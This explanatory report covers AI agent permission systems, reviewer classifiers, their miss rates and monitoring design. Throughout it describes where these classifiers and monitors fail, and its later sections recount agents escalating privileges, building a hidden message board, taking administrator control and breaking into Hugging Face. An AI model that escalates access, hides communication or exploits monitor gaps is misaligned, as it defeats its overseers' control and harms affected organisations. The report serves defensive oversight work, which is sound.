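In a separate sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so a high score partly measures agreement with people who may not have been reading. In artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed a prompt injection. These figures all come from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

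Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system ever to provide a guarantee. They also say it doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, because the model could submit a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing reviews its actions. If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to correct the sandbox's boundary, for example by adding one neighbouring folder.

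### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode selects actions for review without depending on a sandbox. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, since the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and changes to files outside the project.

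The user's permission rules still apply first, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise, the commands that most need review would run without it.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second runs only occasionally.

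Unlike the reviewer in Codex, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's comments so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. In Anthropic's tests, adding the comments and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

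Codex's choice has an advantage, however. If the web shop agent has listed the projects that use `shared`, the Codex reviewer can consider that list. Claude Code's classifier never receives the list and has to decide from the developer's words and the proposed command whether "fix the failing test" covers a change to another project's library.

More than twenty standard rules describe what the classifier should block, including destroying data, sending it outside and searching for usable credentials. One rule forbids the agent from changing its own permission settings. The classifier then checks whether the user consented. It should not count a question such as "can we fix this?" as consent, and it should treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A classifier that followed this instruction would have blocked the installation in the Cincinnati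 case, where the head had only asked to keep talking.

Sub-agents need an extra check because the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, which makes every task look authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the parent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user said. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning.

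When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own classifier

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | After the quick check alone | After both stages |
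|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | 8.5% of safe actions blocked | 0.4% of safe actions blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A 17% miss rate is about 9 of the 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it sometimes treated a request like cleaning up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user hadn't necessarily agreed to. Changing the classifier's instructions didn't solve the problem without unacceptable drawbacks.

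In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so letting either one block a command would have stopped 943. A tired person therefore adds almost nothing to the classifier when the danger is obvious. The commands in this study were meant to be clearly dangerous, which may be why the classifier missed a smaller share of them than of the 52 real actions.

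Anthropic offers further evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

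Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research designed attacks on auto mode's classifier, and the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never received, which makes the improvement more credible. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so this test provides little evidence about the classifier. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 5.83% with auto-review and 19.03% with full access, although OpenAI has since changed auto-review.

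Anthropic designed or commissioned all of these tests and used the results to justify making its own product the default. It decided what counted as dangerous, and its employees supplied the real cases. But it published the unfavourable 17% and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes systems.

### An independent test that found 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests that had a clear purpose but often left the exact target unclear. They wrote 128 prompts about four jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket when the queue also holds a colleague's job with a similar name. For each prompt, a fixed policy defined which items the agent was allowed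 to act on.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran each prompt once in an isolated container with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged whether each action stayed within the authorized set. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
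| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 edits to files in the project folder | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Auto mode barely improved the overall outcome. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with it and 29.7% with permission checks off.

Part of the difference between 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% comes from file edits. The test kept records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual tool, it edited those records directly, which auto mode doesn't review. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate evasion, because the agent used the tool it had. A team that keeps live records in a project can close this review gap by moving them elsewhere or adding a permission rule for those files.

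The miss rate is still 70.3% without the file edits, so most of the difference has another cause. The benchmark deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. A command that cancels one job looks routine whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that would show the owner. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on how broad a command is, which would explain why it tended to stop large deletions and miss precise ones. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had noticed, so they may have been easier to recognise.

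The 81.0% also depends heavily on one job, removing stored files, which accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 64%. The study covers one model and simulated tools, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it protects. Ji and colleagues say neither of their miss rates is directly comparable with Anthropic's. A developer who names the exact file or job can expect a miss rate closer to Anthropic's, while one who writes "clean up the old ones" may get a rate closer to Ji and colleagues'.

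### Letting the reviewer see what a command did

A reviewer that reads only a command can't know what it will do, because the effect may depend on files the command uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build leftovers and recompile. The agent's command deletes only the leftovers in one project, but the same command deletes the source code and its history in another project because its build file is different.

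The Caper system runs a command before anyone approves it. It saves the state of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and hides the output from the agent. While the command runs, Caper records its requests to the operating system, then condenses the record into a list, a few kilobytes long, of changed files, attempted connections and any reading of credentials. A reviewing model compares the list with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

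The evidence then comes from the operating system and doesn't depend on how the agent describes its command. On 682 development tasks with a built-in danger, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, against at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins, while the six other systems let harm through in 35.3% to 94.1%. Text-based reviewers tended to block both a dangerous command and its safe twin because they couldn't tell them apart.

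Caper's designers built this benchmark of 102 tasks themselves and ran each task only once. The hidden damage in the tasks was to files, which are what Caper records best. One of the six systems was auto mode, but with a different company's model as the classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the product that Anthropic sells. Caper can't undo anything that has left the machine, so it needs the network off. It would suit the web shop's repair, where the reviewer could check that a build script had changed one file in `shared` and nothing else, but a request to change the live customer database still needs a decision beforehand.

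### Why most blocks can be false

A classifier that blocks only 0.4% of safe actions may still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because safe actions are so much more common than violations. Let v be the share of actions that are real violations, m the share of violations the classifier misses, and f the share of safe actions it blocks. Then

share of blocks that are false = f(1 − v) / [f(1 − v) + (1 − m)v]

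The table applies Anthropic's figures, f = 0.4% and m = 17%, to 10,000 actions. The violation rates are assumptions, since nobody has published the true rate.

| Violations | Caught | Missed | Safe actions blocked | Share of blocks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 in 100) | 83 | 17 | 40 | 32% |
| 10 (1 in 1,000) | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 83% |
| 1 (1 in 10,000) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 98% |

With these error rates, most blocks are false when violations are rarer than about 1 action in 200. Even so, in the middle row, the classifier still stops about eight of ten violations and blocks only 48 of 10,000 actions.

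If the agent receives the refusals and finds another way, each of the 40 false blocks leads to one retry. If a person has to judge all 48 blocks, about five in six will be false alarms, and the person may soon start overruling them without reading them, as the testers did with prompts. This is a good reason to let the agent try a safer approach before the harness involves a person.

The same arithmetic explains why Claude Code's classifier has a second stage. The quick check alone would catch about 9.3 of the ten violations, one more than the full system, but it would also block about 850 safe actions, and few developers would leave it on.

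A sandbox reduces false blocks by keeping routine actions away from the reviewer. Suppose only 720 of the 10,000 actions need review, as in OpenAI's illustration, and all ten violations are among them. At the same error rates, the reviewer would block about three safe actions and eight violations, so only about a quarter of its blocks would be false. The real share of false blocks would probably be higher, because actions that leave a sandbox are harder to judge than those that stay inside. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed.

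### Choosing a decider for each request

Many tasks need more than one of these deciders. In the web shop, an administrator's rule should block the agent from the payment settings and its own list of permissions, because fixing a test never justifies access to either. The sandbox can allow downloads from the package registry without asking anyone.

A reviewing model suits frequent requests for actions that are easy to reverse, such as running a build tool that needs a temporary folder outside `shop`. Its mistakes there do little harm, and reviewing every such request would leave the developer with less attention for more important ones. The results on ambiguous requests are a reason not to rely on it when the danger is picking the wrong one of two similar targets, especially if the choice depends on information the model doesn't receive.

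The developer should decide whether the agent may write to `shared`, because they know about the other three projects that use it. They should also decide on any change to the live database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Asking rarely may not be enough to make people read the requests, since the testers approved many dangerous commands even early in a session. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, so it might also help to ask the developer whether the agent may change a library that three other projects use, instead of showing them a long shell command, though nobody has tested this yet.

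## Detecting attempts to gain more access

An administrator's rule, a person or a reviewing model usually approves or refuses requests one at a time. Monitoring has to cover what those decisions leave out, including what the agent does after a refusal and any change to its access that nobody approved.

### Four events and their responses

| Event | Example in the web shop | Response |
|---|---|---|
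| Denied request | The agent asks to write in `shared`, and the developer refuses | Record the denial and give the agent the reason |
| Repeated request | The agent asks for the same folder again, with no new information | Stop the turn after a few attempts and ask the developer |
| Attempted change to policy | The agent tries to edit the list of writable folders, and the kernel blocks it | Pause the task and alert a person |
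| Successful change to policy | `shared` is on the list, and nobody approved it | Stop the agent, restore the approved list, revoke its access and check everything it has done since |

An attempt to change the policy should trigger an alert even if it fails, because a successful one could remove the limits on everything else. Such attempts aren't always hostile. In Hossain and Mahmud's experiment, agents made them while doing what the user had asked, so whoever answers the alert should read the user's request first.

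If an agent succeeds in changing its access policy, a protection has failed, and the team has to find out which one. Other agents may be running under the same altered policy, so the team has to check them too.

### Innocent denials and rising privilege

A denial often results from incomplete settings, so if every denial set off an alert, people would soon stop reading the alerts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode blocks some routine company actions, such as writing to a team's cloud storage, until someone lists the destination as trusted. Anthropic suggests reviewing denials to decide what to add. OpenAI similarly uses its Codex logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts and where the settings need adjusting.

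The order of the attempts tells a reviewer more than their number. Suppose two agents in the web shop each meet three refusals:

| Attempt | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Download a library from an unlisted site | Write a file in `shared` |
| 2 | Download it from a second unlisted site | Run a command outside the sandbox |
| 3 | Download it from a third unlisted site | Run a command as administrator |

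Session A probably needs another entry on the allowlist. In session B, the agent asked for more power after each refusal, and the last request would have given it control of the machine. A monitor can catch this by ranking operations according to how much access they give. It flags a task if the agent meets a refusal of action a and later attempts an action b with

level(b) > level(a)

This rule should count technical failures as refusals. In the Cincinnati case, the agent moved from the project to an outside account and then to the whole machine, partly because missing programs kept stopping it. A rule that ranked outside accounts above the project would have flagged its third attempt, before it installed anything for the whole machine.

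OpenAI describes a similar sequence from May 8, 2026. An agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to compromise the internal package service to reach the files, and failed. Someone reviewing this sequence could have corrected the task and checked the service.

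A flagged sequence can still be legitimate, because a repair may need a database program that only an administrator can install. The flag is a reason for a person to review the whole task.

A model can also review an agent's whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, then added a monitor that reads the entire session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so an agent may respect a limit at the start of a session and break it later.

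### What to record, and where

To reconstruct a sequence like session B, a team needs five kinds of record:

- Tool calls, with the user's request, the arguments and the results.
- Operating-system events, such as new processes and allowed or refused file operations.
- Proxy logs of allowed and denied connections.
- Approvals, with the request, the verdict, the time and who decided.
- Policy versions, with each change and the account that saved it.

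Operating-system logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and OpenAI notes that security staff must then work out why. So when security software flags something unusual in Codex, an AI triage agent reads the original request, tool calls, approvals and network decisions. It helps the security team separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs escalation.

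Surapani and colleagues would also record which rule produced each decision and what authority the agent had at the time. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to email the user's salary details to a stranger. The enforcement point refuses both the salary lookup and the email because neither is part of the task. The record links both refusals to the user's session and to the untrusted invitation, so the user can see what happened and contest a mistaken refusal.

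Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments, though they treat such industry surveys as indicative only. Shared credentials make tracing harder. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used one login for the package service, so a log entry under that login could have come from any of them.

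The agent must not be able to alter any of these records. A log in `shop` fails this test because the agent may write there. A collector outside the sandbox can receive each entry as it occurs and refuse edits and deletions. Surapani and colleagues also recommend hash chains, which make tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. Each new fingerprint covers the new record rᵢ and the previous fingerprint:

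hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If someone alters an old record, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute the fingerprints, so the collector should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. Backups are still necessary because the fingerprints can't restore a lost record.

Complete logs can also contain passwords and personal data, which makes the logs themselves a target. The team should remove sensitive fields before storing an entry, limit who can read the logs, and delete logs it no longer needs.

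### Joining the logs in the web shop

Suppose the web shop's team keeps shared preferences in a file in `shop`. A sync program outside the sandbox copies them into the harness's protected policy. By mistake, it also copies the list of writable folders.

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Operating system | Refused a write to `tax.py` in `shared` |
| 10:03 | Proxy | Allowed a download from the registry |
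| 10:04 | Tool calls | The agent edited the preferences file in `shop` |
| 10:05 | Policy versions | The sync program replaced version 7 with version 8 |
| 10:06 | Operating system | Allowed a write to `tax.py` in `shared` |

The approvals log has no entries for this period. Each log looks normal by itself. The agent is allowed to edit files in `shop`, the sync program is allowed to save new policy versions, and the kernel applied the current version correctly both times. A reviewer can see only from the combined logs that version 8 opened `shared` without approval, just after the agent had edited the file that the sync program copies from.

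The harness can make this comparison automatically. Let P₇ and P₈ be the permissions in the two versions, and G the additions that someone entitled to do so has approved. The harness should load version 8 only if

P₈ \ P₇ ⊆ G

Here the left side contains permission to write in `shared` and G is empty, so the harness would reject version 8 before the agent could write at 10:06. The team would then restrict the sync program to copying settings that cannot add permissions.

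Joining the logs requires every entry from a session to include the same session identifier and the version number of the policy in force. The clocks must also agree, because a two-minute error could make the agent's edit appear to come after the policy change it caused.

### Comparing the running configuration with the approved one

Access can also widen through a software update, an administrator's mistake or a fault in the harness. A team should therefore regularly compare the agent's actual permissions with its approved ones, including current grants. Any permission the agent has without approval warrants an alert. An approved permission that the agent lacks may stop its work but doesn't widen its access.

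The comparison with the approved copy has to use the settings in effect after the harness has combined all its settings files. Claude Code has commands for inspecting these settings. The comparison program should run outside the agent's sandbox, and the approved copy should be stored where the agent can't change it.

On July 5, responders discovered an unauthorized account, unauthorized plugins and changed settings on OpenAI's package service. Agents had first gained administrator access to the service on June 26. A daily comparison of its accounts with an approved list might have exposed the intrusion more than a week earlier.

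A sandbox's settings can be correct but not enforced, for example when it keeps running without a kernel feature it needs. A test program can check enforcement by attempting a harmless forbidden write under the agent's limits and confirming that the kernel refuses it. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A typical one is a fake password. Any attempt to use a decoy is a much stronger sign that an agent is seeking more access than an ordinary denial is.

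### Credentials tied to a configuration

A periodic comparison may find a change only after the agent has used its new access. Surapani and colleagues propose binding an agent's credentials to its configuration, so that any change to the configuration cuts off access at once. They are concerned that an agent that installs plugins, connects to new tool servers or rewrites its own standing instructions may keep its name and credentials while gaining abilities that nobody considered when authorizing it.

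When someone authorizes the agent, a program outside it would compute a fingerprint of its configuration:

c = H(instructions, model, tools, memory)

The credentials would work only while the current configuration produced the same c. If the web shop agent added a tool, c would change and the agent's registry token would stop working. Someone would have to authorize the new configuration before the agent could get another token. Surapani and colleagues compare this to measured boot, in which a computer records fingerprints of its software as it starts. They present the idea as a direction for research, not a finished system.

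Exact fingerprints work well for program files and lists of tools, but badly for ordinary language. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions, the fingerprint changes even though the meaning doesn't. The agent's memory may change at every step, so fingerprinting all of it could force constant reauthorization. A fingerprint can also stay the same when the meaning changes. For example, the instruction "follow the team's guidelines" has the same fingerprint after someone rewrites the guidelines. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that such text would have to be "hashed meaningfully", but they give no method.

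A language model could judge whether two versions of the instructions mean the same thing, but the credentials would then depend on another fallible judgment. It would be more practical to fingerprint the policy, harness, model version and tools, and have a person approve changes to standing instructions. The fingerprint can leave out memory if the sandbox and credentials limit the agent regardless of what it remembers.

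### The warnings before July 2026

OpenAI received several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. The table follows its technical report.

| Date | Signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July 5 incident were still unaware of the message board |
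| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan for open services on the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and repaired the service; tests resumed on July 7 |

The June alert shows that detection isn't enough. Responders learned that agents were using the package service to communicate and reach other parts of the network, but the test continued. The July repair cleared the message board, but agents soon rebuilt it.

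OpenAI learned of its role in the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual requests involving the package service's accounts, and the investigation led to Hugging Face on July 20.

In its post about the incident, OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

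Before the incident, OpenAI used models to monitor the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) in most of its internal coding agents and many training runs. These monitors did not run on the cyber tests. OpenAI now requires them for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, it requires them whenever the model can use tools.

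OpenAI is setting a minimum standard of monitoring across its research systems, covering accounts, networks and administrative changes. New sensors on individual machines look for attempts to gain privileges. Under its revised incident plan, OpenAI is defining which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after using what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of such behaviour, so it doesn't show how well they would detect something new. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, which didn't happen in June.

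### Pausing, revoking and calling a person

An automatic response can stop an agent faster than a person can, but it also interrupts legitimate work. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of a needless pause. If the costs are comparable, pausing is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless pause wastes one hour of work and the harm would take 99 hours to repair. A pause is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. When the kernel refuses a single write to `shared`, it has already prevented the harm, so a pause would rarely help. The potential harm from an unapproved policy change is large enough to justify a pause even when the evidence is uncertain.

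OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts follows similar reasoning. The system notifies staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond to an alert.

**Pausing** keeps the agent's work available for inspection. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks pauses the session and alerts the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. A pause in the middle of a database update could leave the data inconsistent, so the harness should normally pause between tool calls. Larger pauses disrupt much more work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to one kind of training on its latest models, partly to expand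 monitoring, though people chose that halt rather than a monitor triggering it.

**Revoking access** can leave harmless parts of the task running, but it must cover everything the agent could use to regain access. On July 19, agents regained administrator access at OpenAI with signing material left over from earlier activity. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. In such a case, responders must also replace the key that signs new credentials. Revoking a credential stops every agent that shares it, which is another reason to give each agent its own.

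**Handing the decision to a person** makes sense when the right decision depends on the purpose of the task. This takes time and attention, and the person may decide wrongly, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Reviewers need the joined records, since an alert about one refused command gives them little basis for a decision.

Teams have little evidence for setting these thresholds. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost never report how often a control blocks legitimate work. A team can start by recording minor alerts without acting on them, then count how many of those would have interrupted ordinary tasks. Severe alerts should pause the agent from the start.

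### The limits of monitoring

Monitoring often detects an action only after it has begun, so it can't replace limits on files, networks and credentials. A monitor may also misclassify an action whose purpose is unclear, or miss a kind of behaviour its designers did not anticipate. Reading a model's chain of thought helps only as far as it reflects what the model is doing.

A lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing happened, especially where monitoring is incomplete. After the July incident, OpenAI began reviewing its models' earlier activity and notifying outside organisations the models may have affected. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26, and that the review was still under way.

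Outsiders can find gaps in monitoring that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. They recommend that outside evaluators continuously check whether monitors cover agents' important actions and reliably flag harmful ones, and whether the right people review the flags.
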